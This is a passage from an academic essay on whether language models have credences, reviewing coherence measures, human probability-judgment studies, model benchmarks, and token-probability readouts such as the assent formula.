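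A better reply appeals to competence, an underlying ability that a given performance may not show. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. People's errors might likewise be lapses from a coherent competence, while a model's errors might occur because it has no such competence. Some evidence supports the claim about people. Most of the physicians whom Tversky and Kahneman confronted with their errors were surprised and dismayed, and did not defend them. The cancelling distortions in the weather studies are also what we would expect if a coherent system produced the reports.

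There is also evidence against the view that people's incoherence is a lapse from a coherent competence. When 58 students read a correct argument that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, and an incorrect argument for the opposite based on resemblance, 65 percent found the incorrect one more convincing. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* contrasts noise models with quantum models, which borrow the mathematics of quantum physics and in which the violations come from the structure of mental representations. If a quantum model is right, people don't have a classically coherent competence from which to lapse.

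The other half, that models have no such competence, also needs evidence. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to models and warn that a failure may result from the wording of a question or the method of testing. It would be one sign of competence if a model's errors disappeared when it saw all the related questions together, and this happened almost completely with a model that Andrews and Sarkar tested. On this reply, then, the dispute depends on what causes each system's errors, which is an empirical question that incoherence alone does not settle.

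### Measuring incoherence

Philosophers who hold that credences need only be coherent *enough* have to say how incoherence is measured. They can use the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book, divided by the size of the bets because doubling every bet doubles the loss. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed measures of this kind. The result depends on how the size of the bets is defined. Someone who sells the agent both bridge tickets for a total of $1.30 is certain to make 30 cents. That is 23 cents for every dollar the agent risks, since she could lose 70 cents on one ticket and 60 on the other. It is 43 cents for every dollar the seller risks, since he could lose 30 cents on one and 40 on the other. It is 15 cents for every dollar of total stake, if the stake on a ticket is its one-dollar prize.

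Andrews and Sarkar use total stake and find the best set of bets with a linear program, a standard method for optimising a quantity under constraints that involve only multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. It works as follows:

1. List all the outcomes that the claims can distinguish. For the bridge there are two: it reopens by June or it doesn't.
2. Choose a stake for each claim, positive for buying a ticket and negative for selling one. The sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1.
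3. Calculate the net payoff in each outcome. Each ticket contributes its stake times the truth value (1 or 0) minus the stated probability.
4. Find the stakes that make the worst of these payoffs as high as possible.

For the bridge, the best choice is to sell half a ticket on each claim, so both stakes are −0.5. If the bridge reopens, the payoff is −0.5 × (1 − 0.7) − 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.15 + 0.30 = 0.15. If it stays shut, the payoff is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. Any other division of the stakes gives a lower payoff in one of the two outcomes.

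The same 0.15 is also a distance. Moving from (0.7, 0.6) to (0.55, 0.45) changes each number by 0.15, and every other coherent pair requires a larger change to at least one of them. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake always equals the largest change to any one probability needed to reach the nearest coherent set, where "nearest" means that this largest change is as small as possible. The profit can't exceed this amount because, under any coherent set of probabilities, each bet's expected payoff is at most its stake times the change to that claim's probability. The expected payoff per unit of total stake is therefore at most the largest change, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one. The rest of the proof uses the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, to show that some set of bets reaches this limit.

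Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, instead measures an agent's incoherence by the distance from her credences to the closest coherent ones, and argues that reducing this distance can be worthwhile even for someone who will never become fully coherent. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine 2024) defines a family of such measures, one for each way of scoring the gap between two probabilities.

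These measures can rank the same agents differently. The probabilities 0.52 and 0.52 add up to 1.04, as do 0.99 and 0.05, and the two pairs are equally incoherent by the largest correction or by squared distance. Hess and Levine also consider a measure derived from the logarithmic score, which rates the second pair about ten times as incoherent as the first because changing 0.99 to 0.97 triples the estimated chance of being wrong. Someone who cares about rare disasters has a reason to prefer this measure.

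### Looking for a threshold

A threshold would have to be a number on one of these scales, and an agent's score depends on which questions she is asked, so one would have to choose the questions before setting a limit. A model's incoherence is zero if it answers only the question about p, and rises to 0.15 if it also answers the one about not-p. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding claims can only raise their measure or leave it unchanged. The score also depends on how finely the questions divide the possibilities. If ten incompatible outcomes, one of which must happen, each get 0.13, the total is 1.3, as in the bridge example, but the largest correction to any one probability is only 0.03.

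People's results make a natural limit even harder to find. In the second weather experiment, the judged probabilities of "A but not B", "B but not A" and "A and B" together exceeded the judged probability of "A or B" by 48.7 points on average. Removing that excess would take a correction of about 0.12 to each of the four judgments, so a bettor could guarantee about 12 cents per dollar staked against the average judgments. Since averaging can't raise this measure, the individual participants were, on average, at least as incoherent. With a limit of 0.10, a typical student would therefore not count as having credences about the weather, while with a limit of 0.20, the bridge pair would count as credences. Zero is the only limit that doesn't look arbitrary, but choosing it means accepting the strict view. Hess and Levine suggest saying that a model "has beliefs" when its incoherence is close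 to zero, but they don't say how close.

Random answers provide another reference point. If someone picks two numbers between 0 and 1 at random and uses them as probabilities for a claim and its negation, the average incoherence is one sixth, or about 0.17. About half of such random pairs are no more incoherent than 0.7 and 0.6, so the bridge pair by itself is no evidence that the agent's two answers are related. A researcher can compare many pairs of answers with the same answers shuffled between questions. If the real pairs are no more coherent than the shuffled ones, there is little reason to think that a single state produces both answers in a pair. Doing better than chance is a very low bar, though, because even a program that always prints 0.5 satisfies the complement rule perfectly.

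The pattern of errors seems to be a better guide than their size. For example, three forecasters could all be 0.15 away from coherence, on average, on claims and their negations, and a limit on size would treat them alike. The first forecaster's totals for each claim and its negation scatter evenly around 1, so averaging her answers may recover a coherent opinion. The second one's totals are always 1.3 because she adds 0.15 to every probability, and anyone who knows this can subtract it. The third one's totals depend on whether the question mentions coffee, and there is no opinion to recover until someone works out why coffee matters.

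This suggests testing whether a single coherent set of probabilities, combined with a simple account of the errors, can predict the answers to many questions. Zhu and colleagues did something close to this when they fitted 20 kinds of judgment about each pair of weather words with three underlying probabilities and a few numbers describing the distortion. Predicting answers left out of the fit would be stronger evidence. A good result would justify treating the answers as signs of one coherent state, but that state need not be a belief. A model trained on human writing could copy the human pattern of errors, in which case the coherent state might belong to the people who wrote the text. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's deviations resemble people's.

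## Tests of the probabilities that models state

In most tests of coherence in language models, researchers choose claims whose logical relations they know, ask a model for the probability of each claim in a separate conversation, as in the bridge example, and check the answers against a rule that all coherent probabilities satisfy. They use separate conversations because if a conversation already contains the model's answer of 0.7 for a claim, the model can subtract it from 1 to get the probability of the claim's negation. Separate conversations also match ordinary use, in which different people ask a model related questions.

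These checks don't require outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could ask a model about a stock's return on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead and measure the incoherence of its answers immediately. The incoherence was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents of guaranteed profit per dollar staked, compared with 15 cents for the bridge pair.

### Early results

In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu, one of the developers of the Bayesian Sampler, and Thomas Griffiths tested four language models on rules like those that Costello and Watts had used with people. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports that they found the same signatures of incoherence as in human judgments. They also repeated their questions. The variance of a model's answers was highest when their mean was about one half and lowest when it was close to 0 or 1, as it is for people.

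The Bayesian Sampler predicts such a curve. For a woman who imagines eight futures per question and has a β of 1, the standard deviation of her reports is about 0.14 when her credence is 0.5 and about 0.08 when it is 0.1. But the curve is weak evidence that a model samples this way, because answers that average 0.97 on a scale that ends at 1 have little room to vary, however the model produces them.

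In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) collected claims whose truth is unsettled, so a model could not pass by remembering the answers. They obtained probabilities by several established methods and concluded that the models of the time could not represent probabilistic beliefs rationally and coherently.

These models are old, and newer ones may resemble people less. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, had 25 to 30 people judge each of 210 inferences and gave the same inferences to eight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. People's judgments varied, and the models consistently failed to reproduce the human distributions. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that Andrews and Sarkar studied closely, answered 95 percent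 of their questions the same way all five times it was asked.

### Claims and their negations

In *OptimismBench*, the largest test of pairs like 0.7 and 0.6, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models how likely success was and, separately, how likely failure was. The two answers should total 100 percent, but fourteen models' totals averaged more than 100 and two models' averaged less. One model averaged 116.6 and another 92.3. The total for a single pair could fall on the other side of 100 from the model's average. GPT-5.4's totals averaged 110, but it gave the student a 72 percent chance of passing and a 20 percent chance of failing, a total of 92.

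Cho and Koshiyama misleadingly call it optimism when a model's probabilities for success and failure total more than 100 percent. Their score is the probability of success minus the difference between 100 and the probability of failure. This equals the total minus 100, so a model that gives 70 to success and 60 to failure gets the same score as one that gives 60 to success and 70 to failure. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models with the highest scores, gave success an average of about 57 percent and failure about 56, which is too high a total to be coherent but hardly favours success.

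Cho and Koshiyama repeated each question five to ten times, and accounts that use noise to explain human judgment cannot explain average totals of 116.6 or 92.3 for a claim and its negation. One influence on the models' totals is the training that follows text prediction. Qwen3-14B's totals averaged 116.1 before this training and 99.9 after it. Llama-3.1-70B's totals averaged 96.9 before and 112.2 after, although the earlier version often failed to give a usable answer.

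Li and colleagues used items to which exactly one of three labels applies, and asked about each label and its negation. When the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B stated its probabilities, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. Most sums were close to 1, but 70 percent of the model's answers were either 0.95 or 0.05, and a model that answers this way produces sums that are either almost exactly 1 or off by about 0.9. In 47 of 480 pairs, it gave both a statement and its negation a probability above one half.

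A model can nearly satisfy the complement rule and still violate additivity by a larger amount. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, missed the complement rule by only 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 instead of 1. It gave each label an average of 0.380, whereas coherent answers would average one third, and adding the three labels together triples this small excess.

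*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* reports far better results for GPT-5. In an earlier experiment, people had judged how likely Trump and Biden were to win various states in the 2020 American presidential election. The researchers ran 553 sessions with GPT-5, giving it the age, sex, education and home state of a different participant in each. The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for Trump and Biden winning the same state differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for people. A person can evidently give two probabilities within minutes of each other that are as inconsistent as the bridge pair.

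However, the comparison makes GPT-5 look better than it should, because the model did not answer each question in a separate conversation. It could see its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it gave Biden's chances in Ohio after Trump's, it could still see its figure for Trump and only had to subtract that from 100%. This shows that GPT-5 can apply the complement rule to numbers it can see, but the usual design tests a different ability.

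### Conjunctions, evidence and easier questions

GPT-5 did less well on conjunctions, which came later in the same sessions, when most of its answers about single states were no longer in its context. It rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts in 18.8 percent of cases, compared with 58.5 percent for people. It almost never rated a conjunction as more likely than both parts, whereas 37 percent of people's errors were of this kind.

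GPT-5 also rated "p or q" below one of its parts in 18.7 percent of cases. Across the sessions, the two kinds of error correlated at 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. The researchers suggest that a single mechanism produces both errors in GPT-5. A simple candidate is the addition rule, Pr(p) + Pr(q) = Pr(p and q) + Pr(p or q). If a model follows this rule and rates "p and q" 0.1 above q, it must rate "p or q" 0.1 below p, so the second error would result from following the rule.

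Cho and Koshiyama found even fewer conjunction errors in separate questions. Their five models with full results rated a conjunction too high in 0 to 10 percent of cases in English, but the test had only ten sets of questions, so these rates are based on very few errors. But when the evidence for an outcome grew stronger step by step, the same models gave the outcome a lower probability in 28 to 33 percent of comparisons. This is like rating a bridge with three repaired spans less likely to reopen than one with two.

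Cho and Koshiyama count these reversals as violations of the probability axioms, but the axioms do not require a third repaired span to raise the chance of reopening. Someone could coherently think that it lowers the chance, perhaps because a bridge project at that stage has usually run out of money. The reversals are probably mistakes about what the evidence supports, since the evidence was meant to point one way. Their rate therefore measures how well the models judge evidence, while the low rate of conjunction errors measures coherence. The difference between the two rates does not show that one axiom is harder to follow than another.

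A similar doubt applies to a figure in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a 2026 workshop paper by Matta, Naphade and Zou that introduces a test named CoherenceBench. They report that models assign lower confidence to logically easier questions 31 percent of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration leave these violations unchanged. The researchers make a question easier by supplying the first of its two steps. For example, if Bianchi designed the bridge, "When was the designer of the bridge born?" becomes "When was Bianchi born?"

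The 31 percent comes from sampled answers rather than stated probabilities. In a companion paper, Matta and colleagues explain that they sampled 16 answers from one Qwen model and used the share that agreed as its confidence. When the model stated its confidence, the rate was only 4.9 percent, because it was nearly certain of everything and two numbers close to 1 can hardly be in the wrong order. This near-certainty also led to large violations of additivity. When they summed the model's stated confidence in the different answers it had given to one factual question, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average, as if the model were almost sure of six incompatible answers.

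It's also doubtful that all of the 31 percent are violations. Suppose a man is sure that Rossi designed a bridge that Bianchi in fact designed, and knows that Rossi was born in 1901. He will be confident about the two-step question, which asks when the bridge's designer was born, and much less confident about when Bianchi was born. This would be incoherent only if he accepted that Bianchi was the designer. Some of the model's lower confidence on "easier" questions may come from this kind of ignorance.

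### How the setting changes the result

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the daily returns of a stock over the previous 60 trading days and divided the next day's possible return into four ranges. The ranges and their combinations make 14 events, and the models were asked for the probability of each event in a separate conversation. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent. A bettor could make a guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against its probabilities, compared with 19.9 cents against those of Mistral Small 3.2, a small open-weight model. A program that always answered 0.5 would lose 25 cents per dollar, because it would give 0.5 to each of the four ranges, whose probabilities must add up to 1.

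GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the events were more closely related. Its incoherence rose when the questions covered two stocks or two days together. Because extra questions can only raise the measure of incoherence, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events with closer or looser logical links. The closer links raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.1 cents for two stocks and 0.2 cents for two days.

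Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in the worst cases multiplying the incoherence by about ten. These included remarks that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 percent. The most harmful were an expression of optimism and an admission that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70 percent. Because each remark accompanied all 14 questions, a forecaster who mistakenly treated the battery level as evidence about the stock could still have been coherent. But if the figure draws every answer towards 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its complement will add up to more than 1.

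When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 questions in one conversation, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Li and colleagues found that putting ten related questions to Jev in a single request, instead of separately, changed its answers no more than repeating a request did. Its answers missed the complement rule by 0.064 either way. So GPT-OSS-120B seems able to make its answers fit together when it is given all the questions together, while Jev seems to answer each question as if it were the only one.

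### An unstated cause

Potash tests a rule with more parts. Suppose that whether the bridge reopens depends on whether the contractor is reliable, which nobody has stated but which her record makes more or less likely. The probability of reopening then has to be a weighted average:

Pr(reopens) = Pr(reliable) × Pr(reopens if reliable) + Pr(unreliable) × Pr(reopens if unreliable).

This is the law of total probability, which follows from additivity and the definition of conditional probability. In one of Potash's items, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent, and the *Vigoum Gazette* reports that the plant will stay open. A model has to infer from the reports and track records how likely the *Gazette* is to be careful. The correct probability is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance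 of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so its overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307.

Potash asks a model the five questions in five separate conversations and compares the direct answer with the one implied by the other four. The gap is the difference between their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1 to 2 percent is about as large as one from 33 to 50 percent. Near one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. If a model directly answered 0.4 for the plant and its other answers implied 0.307, the gap would be 0.41.

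### Noise and persistent incoherence

To separate noise from persistent incoherence, Potash worded some of the questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". For example, gaps of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 across the three wordings of an item average zero and look like noise, whereas an item with gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a persistent gap of about 0.4.

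An average of three gaps still contains some noise, with a third of the variance of a single gap. Potash therefore estimates the typical size of the persistent part as follows:

(persistent incoherence)² = average over items of (mean gap)² − (variance between wordings)/3.

A noisy but coherent model should score close to zero on this measure. These are the results for seven models, in log-odds:

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) |
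|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps scatter around nonzero values, which averaging would not remove. DeepSeek is almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few. The estimates of persistent incoherence come from only 57 items and have wide intervals, so Opus's estimate of zero does not establish that it is more coherent than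 GPT-6.1 Sol.

Repeating a question in the same words is a weaker check than rewording it. Averaging five answers from GPT-OSS-120B removed little of its incoherence because the answers hardly varied. Li and colleagues asked Jev everything twice and calculated that variation between repeats would produce an average deviation of 0.013 from the complement rule, a fifth of the deviation they found. But they did not systematically reword their questions. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same when exactly one of three labels applies, differed by 0.060 on average. Much of its apparent incoherence could therefore be sensitivity to wording.

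Lasting gaps don't prove that the underlying state is incoherent, since on the noise accounts coherent credences can produce them too. But the gaps would be small in a case like the textile plant. Suppose someone has exactly the right credences, and every report she makes is drawn towards one half as those accounts describe, with an error rate d of 0.1. The average gap between the probability she reports for closure and the one her other reports imply would be 0.045. Even with a d of 0.25, about the level in the Irish weather study, the gap would only be 0.07. Distortion of this sort could explain the gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus, but it is unlikely to explain all of Gemini's 0.28 or Haiku's 0.35.

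Longer reasoning did not make the models' probabilities more coherent. The two models with the smallest average gaps used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that led to more reasoning did not produce more coherent probabilities than the others.

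### Arithmetic and judgment

All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the textile plant and similar invented problems when the text supplied every number, with average gaps of at most 0.055. Each such problem has one correct answer, so if a model calculates the direct probability and the four others correctly, the results have to agree. When Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios included a base rate, such as a 25 percent chance of admission, every model repeated the figure, and the excess in the totals disappeared.

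This kind of coherence doesn't help to decide whether a model has credences. People can work out a probability and then believe the result, but a program that does arithmetic and believes nothing would pass the same test. Problems without numbers are more informative, since a model has to supply its own. If the text says only that careful sources are "almost always correct", the model has to choose a number in each of the five conversations, and it can easily choose a different one each time.

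Vague wording accounts for only part of the difficulty. Six of the seven models had average gaps of just 0.04 to 0.11 when they had to work out from a verbal description which of three faults a machine had. The gaps were largest for fictional claims that combined several smaller claims, each covered by verbal reports from sources of varying reliability. The average gap on these was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

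The same models passed the simplest checks in almost every case. When Potash added up each model's probabilities for the possible states of the unstated cause, the median difference from 1 was at most 0.02 for every model. This check is easier than the law of total probability because a model that can estimate how likely a source is to be careful needs only one subtraction to get the probability that the source is careless. The model will be coherent if it reaches the same estimate in both conversations. With the law of total probability, a model might answer the direct question from a general impression of the reports and the conditional questions by careful calculation. The direct question includes no instruction to consider the *Gazette*'s reliability first, weight the two possibilities and add them up. The test also requires five answers, and the model could make a mistake in any of them.

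Potash's models nearly always passed a check that Cho and Koshiyama's models failed by up to 17 points. This may be because Potash's models are newer, or because his items contain records from which to calculate, while Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios about students and shops contain no figures. The two studies share no models, so we cannot tell from them which difference matters more.

Incoherence, like coherence, can come from mere arithmetic. Andrews and Sarkar give an example in which GPT-OSS-120B assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. In sixtieths, the three figures are 24, 23 and 49, and the model had been shown exactly 60 past days. It probably tried to count the days in each range and made a mistake. In keeping with this, Andrews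 and Sarkar found that the model became more coherent when the question included the counts for the four ranges.

A model can also misread a question. One of Potash's items gives the results for 300 batteries, some of which technicians had charged slowly. Slow charging had been more common on the production line where slowly charged batteries did better. Asked how likely a random battery would be to keep its capacity *if* someone charged it slowly, DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share of the slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. Its answers to the component questions were all correct and implied 0.605. It seems more natural to say that DeepSeek answered the wrong question than that it had conflicting opinions about the one it was asked.

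### Incoherence and error

Potash had the correct probability for every item, and so could test whether incoherence goes with inaccuracy. Within every model, direct answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with gaps above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with gaps of at most 0.1, although for GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus this comparison rests on only two and four large gaps, respectively.

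Part of this relation is bound to hold, because a direct answer and an implied one that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. A large gap is therefore evidence of an error, but it doesn't show which answer to correct. The implied answer was usually closer to the truth on Gemini's incoherent items, while the direct answer was usually closer on Haiku's and DeepSeek's. Over all items, the implied answer was better in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model, so always choosing it would usually give the worse answer.

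Difficulty probably explains some of the rest, since a hard item can make a model both inconsistent and wrong. Jev's errors fit this explanation. Its answers missed the complement rule by an average of 0.142 when its probability for the label was near one half, but by 0.018 when that probability was close to 0 or 1. People are also likely to contradict themselves more on subjects they know less about.

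Andrews and Sarkar found a similar relation across models. The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, although guaranteed profits varied about a hundredfold and Brier scores only from 0.197 to 0.216. The narrow range of scores is unsurprising, since nobody can predict a stock's next-day return very well, and that uncertainty adds to every model's score. Always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. Mistral Small 3.2's answers were nearly as incoherent as always answering 0.5, but they scored below 0.25, so they contained some information about which returns were likely.

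### From answers to credences

These results make it hard to argue that incoherence rules out credences in the best models but not in people. A bettor could guarantee a profit of about 12 cents per dollar against the average student's judgments of Irish weather, but only 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. The topics were different, so the comparison isn't fair. Still, any limit on incoherence strict enough to exclude the model on these figures would exclude the average student by a wide margin.

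Coherent answers are not enough to establish credences, though, and sometimes it is unclear whose credences they would be. GPT-5 answered the election questions in roles such as that of a 54-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree living in Ohio. Its probabilities may have expressed the opinion it attributed to her, if they expressed anyone's. A novelist could likewise give a character perfectly coherent views about the election without sharing them.

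Developers can also train models to be coherent. Matta and colleagues penalised a model according to how much a Dutch book could win from it. The model became more coherent than one they had trained with the Brier score, including on questions unlike those in the training. This training might give the model a single opinion to report in every conversation, or it might teach the model to adjust its numbers to the form of a question. A test that uses the same forms of question as the training would not distinguish the two.

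The tests can rule out some accounts of how the answers arise. One coherent opinion with evenly scattered errors cannot produce totals that average 116.6. Jev's incoherence has a fairly simple pattern. On average, Jev rates statements about a single label 0.047 too high and "either Y or Z" 0.043 too low, and it is nearly right about "not X". A single coherent set of probabilities, with a fixed correction for each form of question, might therefore account for many of Jev's answers. For the models with persistent gaps in Potash's test, no fixed correction would turn the answers into one coherent opinion, because the gaps differ from item to item and seldom share a direction.

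## Token probabilities and internal states as candidates

Someone who distrusts the numbers a model writes can instead look for its credences in the probability that the output layer gives to "yes" after a question, or in some state among the model's internal activations. Token probabilities have the advantage of always adding up to 1, but only across the possible continuations of a single text. "Yes" can therefore get 0.7 after the question about reopening and 0.6 after the question about its negation.

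### The assent formula

Hofweber and colleagues reach their formula for a model's credence in three steps. The simplest idea is to equate the credence in p with the probability of "yes" after "Is it the case that p?" This gives too low a figure, since the model could also agree by writing "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". So they add up the probabilities of all such replies and write the sum as as(p), for assent. (The probability of a longer reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.) The sum is still too low if the model might avoid the question, for instance by writing that it cannot address such issues. They therefore also add up the probabilities of all the ways to disagree, ds(p), and take a ratio:

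cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model's assenting replies to the bridge question have a total probability of 0.42, its dissenting replies have 0.18, and its evasive replies have the remaining 0.40. Its credence is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18), or 0.7. In practice, a researcher can use just the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which Hofweber and colleagues expect to give a similar result. They prefer not to force a yes-or-no answer, because doing so changes either the text or the model, and they want a formula that applies to every language model in the same way.

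The formula allows incoherence because it only compares assent with dissent after the same question. It does not include the norm that as(not-p) should equal ds(p), and even a model that obeys this norm can produce the bridge pair. Suppose its assent to not-p is 0.18, the same as its dissent from p, but its dissent from not-p is only 0.12. Its credence in not-p is 0.18/0.30, or 0.6. If its dissent from not-p were instead 0.42, the same as its assent to p, its credence in not-p would be 0.18/0.60, or 0.3, and the pair would be coherent.

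### Hedges and rewordings

Keeling and Street call any rule that links token probabilities to credences a bridge principle. They reject three such principles, which match the three steps above. They agree that a credence should not depend on the probability of irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke". But the ratio also discards "probably", "unlikely" and "perhaps", which do express an attitude to the claim. If a model puts 0.70 on "yes" and 0.12 on "probably", the token probabilities give one scale of confidence and the meanings of the words give another, with no obvious way to combine them.

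In an extreme case, the omission makes the formula useless. One model might put 0.97 on "probably" when asked about the bridge, and another might put 0.97 on "unlikely". If both put 0.02 on "yes" and 0.01 on "no", the formula gives each a credence of two thirds, although their answers express nearly opposite opinions.

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedges and boosters so that they can ask whether a model's words match its credence. A model that writes "I am certain that p" is at fault if its credence in p is low, and this criticism would be weaker if such replies helped to determine the credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first half. This works for expressions of certainty but not for "probably", because someone who says that the bridge will probably reopen has not asserted that it will.

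The omission matters little when hedges are rare. Li and colleagues told Qwen3.8-27B to answer in one word, yes or no, and those two answers together typically received about 97 percent of the probability. The measured incoherence hardly changed when they dropped every pair of questions in which that share fell below 80 percent. Hedging therefore doesn't explain the incoherence they found, although Hofweber and colleagues wanted to avoid adding instructions of this kind.

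Keeling and Street also object that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, so basing a formula on one wording is arbitrary. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" differed by 0.106 on average, although the questions stated that exactly one of the three labels applied, which made the two statements equivalent. That is much larger than a difference of 0.01, which would be no worse than the rounding in a person's stated confidence.

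A credence is an attitude to a proposition, but if every wording of a claim has its own number, the formula seems to measure an attitude to a sentence. This is a problem for the possible reply that a model with different credences in two wordings is just incoherent, and that incoherent credences are still credences. Averaging over many wordings would give a single number, but Keeling and Street think this method would need an independent reason to expect the average to reflect the model's credence.

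Even without hedges and rewordings, the probability of saying yes differs from confidence. A woman who is 0.7 confident that the bridge will reopen, and must answer yes or no, will sensibly say yes every time. A model that answered this way would put nearly all its probability on "yes", and the formula would give it a credence near 1. Hofweber and colleagues find it natural that, other things being equal, greater confidence goes with a higher probability of "yes". That may be true, but it would only rank claims by confidence, and the probability axioms apply to numerical degrees of confidence.

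A distorted scale breaks some of the axioms' consequences and leaves others intact. Suppose a model has a credence of one third in each of three outcomes: the bridge reopens in May, in June, or later. Suppose also that its readout doubles the log-odds, as halving the temperature does for "yes" against "no". Odds of 1 to 2 become 1 to 4, so each outcome gets 0.2 and the three add up to 0.6. The complement rule still holds, because a credence of two thirds has odds of 2 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 0.8. So when token probabilities violate additivity, the readout alone may be responsible. But a distortion that treats "yes" and "no" alike cannot make a coherent model reject both a claim and its negation.

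### One model, two readouts

Qwen3.8-27B often rejects both, judging by its token probabilities. Li and colleagues' three-label items were 100 sentence pairs, in which the first sentence could entail the second, contradict it or leave it open, and 60 medical research questions with passages from the relevant papers. The table compares Qwen3.8-27B's two readouts with Jev's answers on the same 480 pairs of questions.

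| Readout | Average gap between the total and 1 | Average total | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 0.736 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.054 | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 31 | 1 |

Exaggeration cannot explain the 196 pairs. The token probabilities of single labels averaged 0.238, so if the readout had only exaggerated coherent credences, those of the negations would have averaged 0.762. They averaged 0.498. A general bias against answering yes explains more of the pattern, but not why the shortfall varied with the kind of statement. Since exactly one of the three labels applies, coherent probabilities would average one third for single labels and two thirds for both "not X" and "either Y or Z". The model's averages were too low by 0.095 for single labels, 0.169 for "not X"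 and 0.232 for "either Y or Z".

Double negatives did not cause the gap either. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison without the labels "contradiction" and "negative", whose negations are double negatives, and the average gap rose to 0.385. The gap was largest for "entailment", where the model gave the label an average probability of 0.11 and its negation 0.42.

The gap was only slightly smaller when the model was more confident. It was 0.272 in the pairs where the model's probability for the label was closest to 0 or 1, and 0.296 where it was closest to one half. In many pairs, the model gave "the label is X" a probability near 0 but gave "the label is not X" a probability well under 1. Both numbers are hard to read as degrees of confidence, since anyone almost sure that the label isn't X should give "the label is not X" a probability near 1. Li and colleagues think the pattern points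 to how this readout handles questions about complements, rather than to uncertainty about the label.

The same model's stated probabilities err in the other direction. The average totals from the two readouts differ by 0.318, so if a single state lies behind both, at least one readout misses that state's average total by 0.159 or more. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is partly a property of the readout.

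A language model's stated probabilities come from the same output layer as its token probabilities. That layer makes "0.7" a likely continuation when a user requests a number, in the same way as it makes "yes" likely when a user requests a word. Token probabilities may therefore be no closer to the model's real opinion, even though the model doesn't have to put them into words.

Greater coherence is also not a good reason to trust one readout over another. Li and colleagues asked the model which of the three labels applied, had it answer with a letter, and rescaled the probabilities of the three letters to add up to 1, which guarantees additivity. These probabilities differed from the yes-or-no probabilities by 0.131 on average, and by 0.085 after they rescaled those too. So two readouts from the same model can both be additive and still assign different probabilities to the same labels.

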